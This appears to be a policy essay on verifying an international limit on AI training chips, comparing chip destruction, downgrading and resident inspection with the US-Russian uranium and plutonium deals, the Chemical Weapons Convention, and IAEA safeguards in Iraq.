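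Output has grown a lot since then. NVIDIA reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier, and each dollar now buys more computing power. If total output grew by a factor of 2.5, the yearly rate that Epoch AI gives for chips sold since 2024, manufacturers now ship about 9 million H100-equivalents a quarter, or around 100,000 a day. At that rate, manufacturers could replace all of the site's chips in about one day.

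Replacing the whole world's stock would take longer. Epoch AI's growth estimates imply a stock of 40 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, which factories would need 13 to 20 months to rebuild at today's output. If output kept doubling every nine months, as it has, they would need only about nine months, because they would make as many chips in that time as in all the years before.

Production shows no sign yet of slowing. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters.

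The table shows how the replacement time depends on production, assuming a world stock of 50 million, near the middle of the range. The third row also assumes that chips last five years and that governments let factories replace only those that wear out.

| Chip production after the destruction | Time to make 100,000 | Time to make 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing at the recent rate | 1 day or less | About 9 months |
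| Stays at today's level | 1 day | 17 months |
| Only what would replace worn-out chips | 4 days | 5 years |
| One-tenth of today's level | 10 days | 14 years |
| Stops | No replacement | No replacement |

Destroying a single site gains little time except in the last row, while destroying the whole stock gains significant time only in the last three rows. The five years in the third row would also shrink if research continued. After five years of threefold annual gains, about 400 chips could do what 100,000 can do today.

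These times are for the world as a whole, and a particular buyer might have to wait much longer. If other countries refused to sell chips to China, it would depend on its own factories. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker in its data, produced about 132,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, Huawei would need 70 days to replace the site's chips and nearly four years to replace China's whole stock of about 2 million. Epoch AI warns that its Huawei figures are rough, and output has probably risen since. Destruction would hold back a country without chip factories for as long as suppliers refused to sell to it. That is a good argument for destroying chips that such a country might seize.

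For a buyer with access to the market, installing the new chips would take longer than making them. The new hardware would take perhaps one to three months to get running, and the larger training run would take another 58 days. Storing the chips outside their racks would cause a similar delay, and the owners could switch them on again if the agreement ended. So while factories stay open, destroying the chips has little advantage over storing them, except against countries that cannot buy replacements.

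Destroying the chips would cause years of delay only if production stopped, but it would then also cost far more. While factories are running, the owner could replace the site's chips with equivalent ones for about $1.5 billion. If the factories closed, no replacements would be available at any price, and customers would lose computing time for which they now pay at least $2 billion a year. Rents would probably rise as the remaining chips grew scarcer, making the loss larger than today's prices suggest.

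## Russian warhead uranium sold as fuel, and the plutonium deal that failed

The 100,000-chip site would earn its owners billions of dollars, but its chips would stay as dangerous as before. The United States and Russia once removed most of the danger from a weapons material while keeping its value. Under the Megatons to Megawatts program, which ran from 1993 to 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. A second agreement, signed in 2000, committed each country to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, but it collapsed.

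### From warhead to reactor fuel

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need 4–5%, and weapons designers want about 90%. Modern enrichment plants raise this share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, and the industry measures the effort in separative work units (SWU).

Thomas Neff, a researcher at MIT, proposed the sale in 1991, when the Soviet Union was falling apart, Moscow needed dollars, and Western experts doubted that Soviet weapons were secure. According to *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*, by Pavlov and Rybachenkov, Russia insisted on diluting the uranium at home because its exact makeup was secret. Both had worked on nuclear affairs for the Russian government.

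The two governments signed a six-page agreement on February 18, 1993. Russia would dilute 10 tonnes a year for five years and 30 tonnes a year after that. Workers cut the metal warhead parts into shavings, burned the shavings to make an oxide, purified it and turned it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. They then mixed the gas with much weaker uranium called blendstock. Timbie (2004), in *Energy from Bombs*, a history by a senior adviser at the State Department, gives the quantities for one year:

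- 30 tonnes at 90% + 885 tonnes at 1.5% = 915 tonnes at 4.4%

Russia diluted the warhead uranium with depleted uranium left over from the Cold War, which it first enriched to 1.5%. Natural uranium would have been a simpler blendstock, but the warhead uranium contained too much uranium-234 and uranium-236, which cause trouble in fuel factories and reactors. The enriched blendstock diluted these impurities enough to meet the industry's standards. Enriching it took about 4 million SWU a year, while the finished fuel contained only 5.5 million. Timbie concludes that diluting warhead uranium is an inefficient way to make fuel and made sense only as a way to get rid of the warheads.

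Russia could have reversed the dilution if the fuel had stayed on its territory. By the standard formula for separative work, turning those 915 tonnes back into 30 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium and 885 tonnes of blendstock would take about 1.1 million separative work units (SWU), roughly a quarter of the work Russia did each year to make the blendstock. A thief, or a country without enrichment plants, could not have re-enriched the diluted uranium. Shipping the fuel to America, where reactors burned it, kept Russia from doing so.

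### How each side checked

The United States had to verify that it was buying diluted weapons uranium, since buying ordinary Russian reactor fuel would have done nothing for disarmament. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, American monitors could visit each Russian plant up to six times a year, for up to five days at a time, with 30 working days' notice. From August 1996 they also had a permanent office at the plant in Novouralsk, where two to four monitors had daily access.

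The monitors put seals on containers, copied Russian accounting records and watched Russian technicians measure the uranium with American detectors. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a known energy, so a detector can measure enrichment without anyone opening the container. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) reports 2,500 to 3,000 such measurements a year. Other instruments, fixed to the outside of the pipes, continuously recorded the enrichment and flow of the warhead uranium, the blendstock and the finished fuel.

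Russia accepted the stricter measures in October 1996 in return for a $100 million advance on later deliveries, but the first pipe instruments still arrived two years late. Russian monitors had matching rights at the American plants, which they visited seven times from 1996 to 1998 to check that the fuel went to reactors.

American monitors never saw Russia take a warhead apart, and about a third of the fuel delivered from 1995 to 1998 left Russia before the checks were in place. The State and Energy departments told GAO that this was deliberate, because they wanted the uranium out of Russia quickly. Livermore wrote in 2013 that the program had assured both governments that the uranium came from dismantled weapons. That is too strong, since officials, including Livermore's own, had told GAO that the pipe instruments could not show where the uranium came from. The uncertainty about its origin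 mattered little, though, because Russia was giving up weapons-grade uranium whether it came from a warhead or a storeroom.

Russia would also have gained very little by cheating. If it had passed off ordinary reactor fuel as diluted warhead uranium, the United States would have lost the disarmament it was paying for but still received usable fuel.

### Money and electricity

When the two countries signed, they expected Russia to earn about $12 billion. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz put the total at about $17 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Uranium Shipment Signals End of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Deal* (2013). The 500 tonnes was enough for about 20,000 warheads, so Russia received around $850,000 for each warhead's worth. Pavlov and Rybachenkov estimate that about $13 billion went directly to the Russian treasury, and that the program supplied almost 3% of Russia's federal revenue in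 1999.

The program supplied nearly 10% of all American electricity over its last fifteen years, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Caitlin Hayden* (2013). Estimates of its share of American reactor fuel vary. Timbie gives 45% for the early 2000s, and Pavlov and Rybachenkov give about half. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013) gives one-third of the enrichment services that American reactors needed over the life of the program. This lower figure probably reflects small deliveries in the first few years.

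### The disputes that nearly stopped it

American uranium companies and a union of enrichment workers had complained in 1991 that the Soviet Union was selling uranium too cheaply. The Commerce Department responded by requiring importers to deposit 116% of the value of their imports, which in practice kept Russian uranium out. A settlement in October 1992 exempted fuel made from warheads, but only for the part of its price that paid for enrichment.

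That left about a third of the price unsettled. American power companies usually buy natural uranium from a mine and pay another company to enrich it. The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) bought the Russian fuel for the government and supplied it to power companies, whose own natural uranium was then left over. Russia was supposed to receive the value of that uranium when USEC sold or used it. But USEC had no use for it, and trade rules kept Russia from selling it in America, so Russia was getting two-thirds of the value of its fuel.

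A 1996 U.S. law gave Russia title to the leftover uranium and a slowly rising quota for selling it in the United States. In June 1998, three Western companies agreed to buy most of it. Within a month, they learned that USEC, which the government was about to privatize, held a large stock of uranium and planned to sell it. They expected those sales to lower prices, so they withdrew.

Russia stopped deliveries for much of 1997 and again from 1998 into 1999. By the end of 1999 it was about 19 tonnes behind schedule, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000). Pavlov and Rybachenkov write that the program was close to collapse.

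In March 1999 the two governments and five companies reached a settlement. Congress paid $325 million for the natural uranium left over from 1997 and 1998, and the Energy Department agreed to keep a stockpile of 22,000 tonnes off the market for ten years. The Western companies got an option to buy the later uranium at a market-linked price with a guaranteed minimum, and Russia could take home whatever they declined.

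The next dispute was over the price of enrichment. USEC had agreed in 1996 to pay a price that rose with inflation, but the market price then fell. In 1999 the newly private company asked the U.S. government for $200 million and considered leaving the program. Officials interviewed possible replacements, and USEC dropped the request. In 2002 USEC and Russia agreed to set the price at a discount to the three-year average of published market prices.

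In May 2000 Russia halted shipments over a lawsuit rather than price. A Swiss company with an old claim against Russia was suing in American courts and might have seized the payments. President Clinton protected the payments with an executive order in June.

Nationalist members of the Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, also objected, arguing in 1999 that Russia was selling its uranium for a tenth of its worth and weakening its defenses. Rybachenkov, testifying for the Foreign Ministry, answered that Russia would still have about 700 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The Duma rejected a proposal to withdraw from the deal.

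The last shipment left St. Petersburg in November 2013. Russia refused to extend the program, although UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, estimates that the country still had about 720 tonnes of highly enriched uranium at the end of 2011. A spokesman for Rosatom, the state nuclear company, cited low uranium prices and asked why Russia should do even more when no other country had diluted as much. Megatons to Megawatts removed only uranium that Russia had already decided it did not need.

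### The plutonium agreement

Plutonium is harder to make harmless than uranium. Weapons uranium can be diluted with a plentiful, harmless form of uranium, and separating the two again takes an enrichment plant. Plutonium has no such form, so it has to be diluted with another element, which a chemical plant can remove. Changing the plutonium itself requires a reactor.

The United States and Russia planned to turn most of their surplus plutonium into mixed-oxide fuel (MOX), a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, and burn it in power reactors. Officials signed the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement in Moscow on August 29, 2000, and in Washington on September 1. Each side would dispose of at least 34 tonnes of plutonium. UNIDIR estimated that this was about a quarter of Russia's weapons-grade plutonium, and the State Department estimated that the combined 68 tonnes was enough for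 about 17,000 weapons.

Russia changed its method first. The Arms Control Association reported that, according to the State Department, Russia's original plan did not suit its energy strategy and was "not financially viable". A protocol signed on April 13, 2010, let Russia burn the plutonium in two fast reactors, the BN-600 and BN-800. Because fast reactors can also produce plutonium, the protocol required Russia to remove the BN-600's outer ring of uranium, where new plutonium forms, and to run the BN-800 so that it made less plutonium than it consumed (International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), 2010).

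Sources disagree on whether the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement ever took effect. The U.S. State Department's *Treaties and Other International Acts Series 11-713.1*, the official American text, says the agreement entered into force on July 13, 2011. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) argues that it never did, because Russia never published the law ratifying it.

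The United States had begun building a MOX plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, but the project was very expensive. In its 2017 budget, the Obama administration proposed ending the project and instead mixing the plutonium with other material and burying it, a method called "dilute and dispose". The Energy Department cancelled the plant in 2018.

President Putin objected in April 2016 that buried plutonium would keep its "breakout potential", because the United States could dig it up and turn it back into weapons material. *Dealing with Russia's concerns about the isotopics of disposed plutonium* (Lyman and von Hippel, 2016) quotes a Rosatom spokesman making the same point: "Any chemical method is reversible." Two senators from South Carolina took Putin's remarks as a reason to keep the plant in their state.

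Russia was right that the United States could technically recover the buried plutonium. But the United States would have had to excavate it and process it in a chemical plant, which would be hard to hide, and it had little need for the material because it already had thousands of warheads. Russia's stronger objection was procedural, because the agreement allowed a method other than reactors only if both governments accepted it in writing.

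On October 3, 2016, Putin suspended the agreement. His decree cited hostile American actions and the American failure to dispose of plutonium as planned. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation*, Russia's conditions for returning included changes to NATO's forces, an end to sanctions and compensation for the damage Russia had suffered. In the decree, Russia also promised not to use the 34 tonnes for weapons.

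Neither country met the target of starting plutonium disposal in 2018. The target was not binding, and the State Department found neither side in violation, as ExchangeMonitor's *Russia, U.S. Have Not Violated Plutonium Disposal Agreement, State Dept. Says* (2018) reported. On October 27, 2025, Putin signed a law ending Russia's participation in the agreement. IPFM thinks the 2016 promise still applies because the new law does not revoke it, but the promise's legal status is unclear.

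### Why the uranium deal worked

American power companies needed fuel every year and were willing to pay for it. USEC paid Russia for the enrichment within 60 days of each delivery, so each shipment was settled separately and Russia would lose income if it stopped delivering. The plutonium had no ready buyers. MOX fuel costs more to make than ordinary fuel, so both governments had to pay to dispose of material they could store more cheaply. Neither lost any income by stopping when relations soured.

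A market price also gave the two sides a neutral reference when they disagreed, though governments had to intervene heavily to create that market. The United States changed its trade rules, bought surplus uranium and held a stockpile for ten years, and the pricing formula came nine years after the agreement.

It probably also mattered that the uranium agreement required only Russia to give up material, and paid it to do so. The plutonium agreement imposed equal duties on both sides, so when the United States chose a cheaper disposal method, Russia could say it was getting less than it had been promised.

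The uranium program also had better timing. Its last delivery reached Baltimore in December 2013, three months before Russia annexed Crimea. Nobody knows whether the program would have survived the sanctions that followed, although American companies kept buying ordinary Russian reactor fuel for years.

### Can a chip be blended down?

Surrendered chips would have a buyer and a market price. Russia earned an average of about $0.9 billion a year from its uranium, less than half the first-year rent that the 100,000-chip site in the worked example would earn. Rental prices are public, so a pricing formula would be easy to write.

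The warhead uranium was diluted to 4.4%, and no amount of uranium at that level will explode like a bomb. Computing power has no such threshold. Slowing chips down reduces the danger only in proportion to the slowdown, and an owner can make up the loss with more chips.

After the United States restricted exports of the best AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed slower versions that met the rules. The H800 had the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but its links to other chips were less than half as fast. The later H20 had full-speed links and slightly faster memory than the H100, but only 15% of its arithmetic speed. The table applies the earlier breakout formula to 100,000 of each, at 50% utilization.

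| Chip | 8-bit operations a second | Link speed between chips | Memory speed | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 2.8 hours | 58 days |
| H800 | 1,979 trillion | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 2.8 hours, if slower links cost nothing | 58 days, if slower links cost nothing |
| H20 | 296 trillion | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 19 hours | 13 months |

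The H800 failed as a downgrade. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, after adapting its methods to the chip's slower links. V3 became the basis for DeepSeek-R1, whose training exceeded the MIRI draft's ceiling. The United States banned exports of the H800 to China in October 2023.

The H20 is much closer to diluted uranium. When a model writes an answer, the chip rereads the model's numbers from memory for every word or part of a word, so memory speed often limits inference more than arithmetic speed does. An H20 can therefore serve users about as well as an H100 on many jobs, but it is far slower at training. A site with 100,000 H20s would need 13 months for the larger run, which would leave other countries plenty of time to respond. If they need the 90 days assumed earlier, they could tolerate about 435,000 H20s at one site,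 compared with 65,000 H100s.

This protection would not last if training methods kept improving threefold a year. After two years, the H20 site could do the equivalent of the larger run in 43 days, faster than the H100 site could at the start. Even before any improvement, the H20 site would pass the MIRI ceiling in less than a day. Slower arithmetic also does little to prevent dangerous inference, since the H20 is good at inference.

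A downgrade would also have to be permanent. Chipmakers can disable parts of a processor at the factory by burning out tiny fuses, which is very hard to reverse. Software limits are much easier to undo. In 2021 Nvidia released a consumer graphics card, the RTX 3060, with a limit on cryptocurrency mining, and within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. A government with physical possession of the chips would try much harder to remove such limits than cryptocurrency miners would.

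Nobody has publicly demonstrated a way to permanently turn an installed H100 into something like an H20. Governments could instead destroy surrendered chips and give their owners new, slower ones. That would keep much of the chips' value for inference, but chip factories would have to stay open, and owners who needed fast arithmetic for science or engineering would be worse off.

Checking a downgraded chip would be harder than checking diluted uranium. A detector can measure uranium through the wall of a container, and uranium can't be made to look less enriched than it is. A chip that runs slowly during a test might run faster afterward if the limit is in software. Mistakes would also be more serious, because an owner who fooled the inspectors would have a training cluster, whereas Russia, had it cheated, could only have sold the wrong kind of fuel.

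Putin's complaint about buried plutonium applies to several ways of keeping chips under inspection. Technicians can replace slow cables, reinstall stored chips and attack software locks, so a rival could reasonably say that all of these methods preserve breakout potential. If an agreement relied on one method and the host later switched to a cheaper one, the two sides could have the same argument that helped end the plutonium deal. An agreement on chips would need to specify who decides whether a substitute method is good enough.

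Reactors eventually burned Russia's uranium. The closest equivalent for chips is wear, but a worn chip can still train models until it fails.

Russia could also spread its sale over twenty years because uranium doesn't become obsolete. At the rate of decline in the worked example, a chip sold after ten years would fetch about 7% of its original price. An agreement that paid owners for surrendered chips would have to collect and pay for them within a year or two, less time than the United States and Russia took to get from their first agreement to their first delivery.

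## Chemical weapons: agents destroyed, some factories converted

Governments kept almost none of their nerve agents and mustard gas, whereas the uranium program removed the danger from a weapons material and sold the rest. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, requires its 193 members to declare any chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection. On July 7, 2023, the treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), confirmed that the last declared weapon had been destroyed. Its inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes (OPCW, 2023).

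Eight states declared chemical weapons: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States, and one that asked the OPCW not to name it, which most observers take to be South Korea. No other treaty has led to the destruction of so much dangerous material in front of international inspectors, so the Chemical Weapons Convention is the best available precedent for destroying AI chips.

### Why the treaty did not allow guarded storage

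Under the Convention, as published by OPCW, members promise never to "develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain" chemical weapons, which would rule out keeping a stockpile even under foreign seals. The preamble's stated aim is to exclude the possibility of use completely. Storage could not do that, because a government that expelled the guards would have working weapons the same day. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of poison gas. Many governments kept stocks for retaliation, and Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s although it had joined the protocol.

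Members also gave up little that they wanted by destroying their agents. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) notes that nerve and blister agents have very few peaceful uses. The Convention lets each member keep up to one tonne for research, medicine and protective work such as testing gas masks. Of the 70,494 tonnes in the most dangerous category, members withdrew 2.9 tonnes (0.004%) for these purposes, according to OPCW (2025).

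The Convention defines destruction as an "essentially irreversible" process, which is a stricter standard than the uranium deal's, since dilution can be reversed. Each owner could choose its method, but could not dump the chemicals at sea, bury them or burn them in open pits.

No state wanted to disarm before its rivals, so the treaty set a common timetable. Each owner had to destroy 1% of its most dangerous weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten. For factories, members had to cut production capacity to agreed levels by the end of the eighth year. American and Chinese negotiators would probably disagree about which rule to copy for chips. Equal percentages would preserve America's roughly sevenfold lead in computing capacity until the last step, while a common ceiling would make the United States give up most of its chips before China gave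 up any.

The treaty also required members to close their weapons factories before they finished destroying their stockpiles. Members had to stop production at once and shut every plant within 90 days, but they had ten years to demolish the plants. An agreement to destroy chips would also need to stop production first, because today's chip factories could replace 100,000 destroyed accelerators in about a day.

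A production ban might hold better for chips than it has for chemical weapons. Only a few companies in the world can make an advanced AI chip, but a Japanese religious cult made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

### How inspectors followed the weapons

A new member had 30 days to declare the location and quantity of its weapons. Inspectors then checked the inventory, sealed the stores and tagged containers for sampling. After that, the member could move the weapons only to a destruction plant, and had to notify the inspectors at least four hours before each shipment left.

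Inspectors stayed at the plant for as long as it was destroying weapons. They checked what arrived, watched the process, took samples, and confirmed that workers had also destroyed the metal parts, such as empty shells. OPCW (2024) reports that inspectors spent 2,572 working days at three American plants in 2023 verifying the destruction of the last 358 tonnes, or about seven days a tonne.

Workers at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky neutralized nerve agent chemically, which left a contaminated liquid. Inspectors also verified the destruction of that liquid at a commercial plant in Texas, and of the rocket motors at a site in Alabama. Finally, they visited the two emptied American depots to confirm that nothing remained.

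Most of this would be easier with chips. A chip has a serial number, an inspector can watch it go through a shredder, and nobody can rebuild it from the fragments. The MIRI draft already requires certified destruction for broken and surplus chips. Inspectors would still need an equivalent of the chemical sample, because an owner could shred cheap processors in the right casings and keep the real chips. A short test of each chip, or of a random selection, just before destruction would catch most substitutions.

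### Twenty-six years and about $40 billion

The treaty's ten-year deadline for destroying chemical weapons passed in April 2007. Members could grant extensions, but only to April 2012. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, more than eleven years after the latest permitted date. The other members let both continue under closer reporting because both were clearly destroying their weapons and nobody would have gained from declaring them in violation.

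The American effort began before the treaty and took more than 30 years. In the mid-1980s the US Army expected to finish by 1994 for about $2 billion. The final cost is estimated at around $40 billion, or about $1.4 million for each of the 27,770 tonnes. Leaking munitions were dangerous to handle, and residents near several depots objected to incinerators, so engineers had to develop other methods. India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, writes that destruction proved much more difficult and costly than expected.

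Chemical weapons were expensive to destroy and earned their owners nothing. Shredding 100,000 AI chips would be quick and cheap, but their owners would lose about $2 billion a year in rent. Chemical weapons had also lost most of their military value. An editorial from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, described the American stockpile as obsolete. The United States and Russia were getting rid of weapons they no longer planned to use, but neither the United States nor China sees its AI chips that way.

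### The 23 factories that survived

The Convention let members convert some of the buildings and equipment that had produced the weapons instead of destroying them. Fourteen members declared 97 production plants. They destroyed 74 and converted 23 to civilian work, finishing in 2018 according to a United Nations paper.

Members were supposed to ask for conversion only in "exceptional cases of compelling need". A request had to justify the plan, including its economic reasons, and explain how the state would avoid keeping a weapons plant on standby. OPCW inspectors visited the plant within 90 days of the request. The full membership then decided, on the advice of the OPCW's Executive Council. If any member objected, the states concerned could negotiate for up to 90 days, after which the members could decide by a two-thirds majority. No single state could block a conversion, whereas the United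 States or China could block almost any decision under the MIRI draft.

An approved plant had to meet several conditions:

- The owner destroyed all equipment specialized for weapons production and removed any special features from the buildings.
- The plant could never again handle the most tightly controlled chemicals, and needed the Executive Council's permission to make anything else that was highly toxic.
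- The converted plant could be no easier to turn back into a weapons factory than an ordinary civilian plant.
- For ten years, inspectors could enter at any time, see every area and take samples, and the owner reported on its activities each year. The Executive Council then decided what monitoring should continue.

NACWC counts seven of the 23 plants as still under OPCW monitoring.

The best-known example is Rabta, southwest of Tripoli. Libya built the complex in the 1980s, claimed it was a pharmaceutical factory, and made mustard gas there. When Libya joined the Convention in 2004, it asked to turn the site into a real pharmaceutical factory that would supply medicines to African countries. The deadline for conversions had passed the year before, so the members amended the rules to give late joiners up to six years.

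The plants in Libya also show how monitoring can lapse. OPCW (2024) reports that four inspections planned for 2023 at converted plants in Libya and Iraq did not take place because both countries were too dangerous. Inspectors visited two of the Libyan plants in 2024. The missed year mattered little, because a converted plant would have needed new equipment to make weapons. But if inspectors missed a year at a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents, its operator could repeat the largest training runs of 2025 six times.

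### Syria's declared and undeclared weapons

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened airstrikes. Syria joined the Convention the following month. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and said it had chemical weapons at 26 locations.

Destroying Syria's chemicals during a civil war was too dangerous, so ships took them out through the port of Latakia. The last shipment left in June 2014, nine months after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. No country would let the most dangerous chemicals be destroyed on its soil, so the United States fitted a cargo ship, the Cape Ray, with neutralizing equipment. The ship loaded the chemicals at the Italian port of Gioia Tauro at the start of July, and by mid-August its crew had neutralized about 600 tonnes in the Mediterranean. Commercial plants on land handled most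 of the rest. When the plant at Ellesmere Port in England finished its share in early August, the OPCW reported that nearly three-quarters of Syria's stockpile was gone.

The removal of Syria's chemicals is an encouraging precedent for moving surrendered chips abroad. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 100,000 H100s in their servers would weigh about 1,600 tonnes, not much more than Syria's chemicals, and they would be far safer to ship. But nobody could put China or the United States in the position of Syria, a weak state that faced an American attack and whose main ally, Russia, had helped to arrange the deal.

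Syria's declaration was false. By the end of 2023, Syria had amended it 19 times, adding a production plant, four research sites, five chemical warfare agents and a large number of munitions. The OPCW judged that the declaration still could not be considered accurate and complete. The government also went on using sarin and chlorine. In 2021 the OPCW's other members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any state.

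After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors into places they had never been able to enter. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that the OPCW suspected about 100 sites beyond the original 26. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that Syria declared another production plant and two storage sites in June.

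Syria destroyed 42 bombs under inspection that August, all of them empty, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. Nineteen of the OPCW's 26 questions about the program were still open. In November, inspectors identified what was probably more weapons equipment, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported.

The OPCW had verified the destruction of everything Syria declared, but this could not show how much Syria had left out. To search for hidden weapons, any treaty member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and only a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council can stop it. No member has ever requested one, even in Syria. The MIRI draft would make such inspections harder to start, because it requires a unanimous vote before each one.

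Even good evidence may not settle a dispute. In September 2026, Russia's ambassador told the UN Security Council that Moscow had "reasonable doubts" about the OPCW's findings against Assad's government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). Russia's own record is also in question. Six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

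Hidden chips would be somewhat easier to find than hidden bombs, and they would wear out, whereas an empty bomb can sit in a bunker for a decade.

### Chips under the Convention's rules

Chips have civilian uses, as the converted plants did, but they would fail the Convention's test for conversion. Even when connected by slow cables, accelerators running inference are much easier to switch to forbidden training than ordinary computers are. To pass the test, the owner would have to remove the accelerators and keep only the building, cooling and power supply for ordinary servers. The owner would lose the income from the chips but keep the power connection, which is valuable because such connections are scarce.

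The Convention treats industrial chemicals differently from sarin, and chips are more like industrial chemicals. Chlorine was a weapon in the First World War and again in Syria, but cities also use it to purify water. The Convention therefore defines a chemical weapon partly by its purpose. Companies may make and trade chlorine freely, but using it to kill people is forbidden. Companies that make some other chemicals with both uses must declare what they make and admit inspectors.

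This system works with few inspectors because making weapons from industrial chemicals takes extra steps that a visitor might notice. The OPCW's 200 industrial inspections in 2024 took 2,223 working days. Occasional visits would not be enough at data centers, because the 100,000-chip site could pass the MIRI draft's training ceiling in under three hours. Inspectors would have to be there continuously, as they were at the chemical destruction plants. Keeping two resident inspectors on duty every day of the year at each of the 86 data center sites that Epoch AI tracks would take about 63,000 working days, 28 times as many as the OPCW's industrial inspections took. The destruction plants closed when the stockpiles were gone, but data center inspectors would have to stay for as long as the chips kept running.

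## Inspected nuclear material in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Nuclear inspectors mostly monitor material that governments lawfully keep, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention left inspectors almost nothing to guard. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons may run reactors and enrich uranium if they promise not to build a bomb and let the IAEA check their stocks. This is the closest existing arrangement to an inspected data center that keeps running.

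The IAEA decides how often to inspect a material by estimating how long a government would need to turn it into a bomb. It aims to detect diversion of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of the same material in spent reactor fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. It counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as roughly enough for a first bomb.

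| Case | Material | Inspections beforehand | Warning | What others did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1990–91 | 48 kg of uranium-235 in reactor fuel | About every six months | None | Bombed Iraq for another reason | Iraq extracted no uranium |
| North Korea, 2002–03 | About 8,000 spent fuel rods | Continuous | 19 days from notice to the inspectors' departure | Condemned it; no UN sanctions until 2006 | Nuclear test in 2006 |
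| Iran, from 2025 | 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% | Nearly daily | Years of reports on a growing stock | Bombed it in 2025 and 2026 | Enrichment plants wrecked, uranium missing |
| Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, 2022 | Six power reactors and their fuel | Regular | Eight days from the invasion to the capture | Protested, then sent inspectors | Russia kept the plant |

### Iraq's plan to use its reactor fuel

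Iraq's research reactors used highly enriched uranium from the Soviet Union and France. The amounts listed in *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, total 12.6 kg of uranium-235 in unused fuel and 35.6 kg in irradiated fuel, which is radioactive and slower to process. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Iraq could have recovered about 25 kg of highly enriched uranium from this stock.

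Iraq had also spent more than $1 billion on secret enrichment plants, but in 1990 they were still years from producing material for a bomb. In mid-August, two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the leadership ordered scientists to use the inspected fuel instead, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 2002). The scientists planned to dissolve the fuel, recover the uranium, enrich part of it further in 50 centrifuges and shape it into a bomb core. The leadership wanted a weapon within six months.

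IAEA inspectors visited Iraq about twice a year. After a visit in November 1990, the IAEA announced that it could account for all the safeguarded material there, as a British minister told Parliament a week later (Hansard, 1990). The announcement was correct, but according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq planned to divert the safeguarded fuel after that visit and turn the uranium into metal by April 1991, about a month before inspectors would normally have returned.

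Iraqi officials knew how the inspections worked, partly because an Iraqi physicist had served as an IAEA inspector. They led inspectors through the Tuwaitha research center, south of Baghdad, along planned routes that avoided the buildings where secret work went on. The inspectors therefore knew how much fuel there was but not what Iraq was preparing to do with it.

By January 1991 Iraq was ready to start extracting uranium. The American-led coalition then began bombing to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and destroyed the equipment at Tuwaitha without knowing about the planned extraction. According to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996), Iraq could otherwise have had enough uranium for one low-yield device by the end of 1991. Iraqi scientists estimated that they could not have assembled the device before the end of 1992. Albright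 thinks they could have done so by the summer or end of 1991, though a missile warhead would have taken much longer.

Inspectors found the fuel intact in May 1991. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) reports that Iraqi workers had moved the used fuel during the bombing and buried it in pits on a farm, and that they readily showed inspectors where it was. Nobody outside Iraq learned of the bomb plan until August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons program, defected to Jordan. The IAEA's head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that respect for its legal commitments was not the reason Iraq had left the fuel alone.

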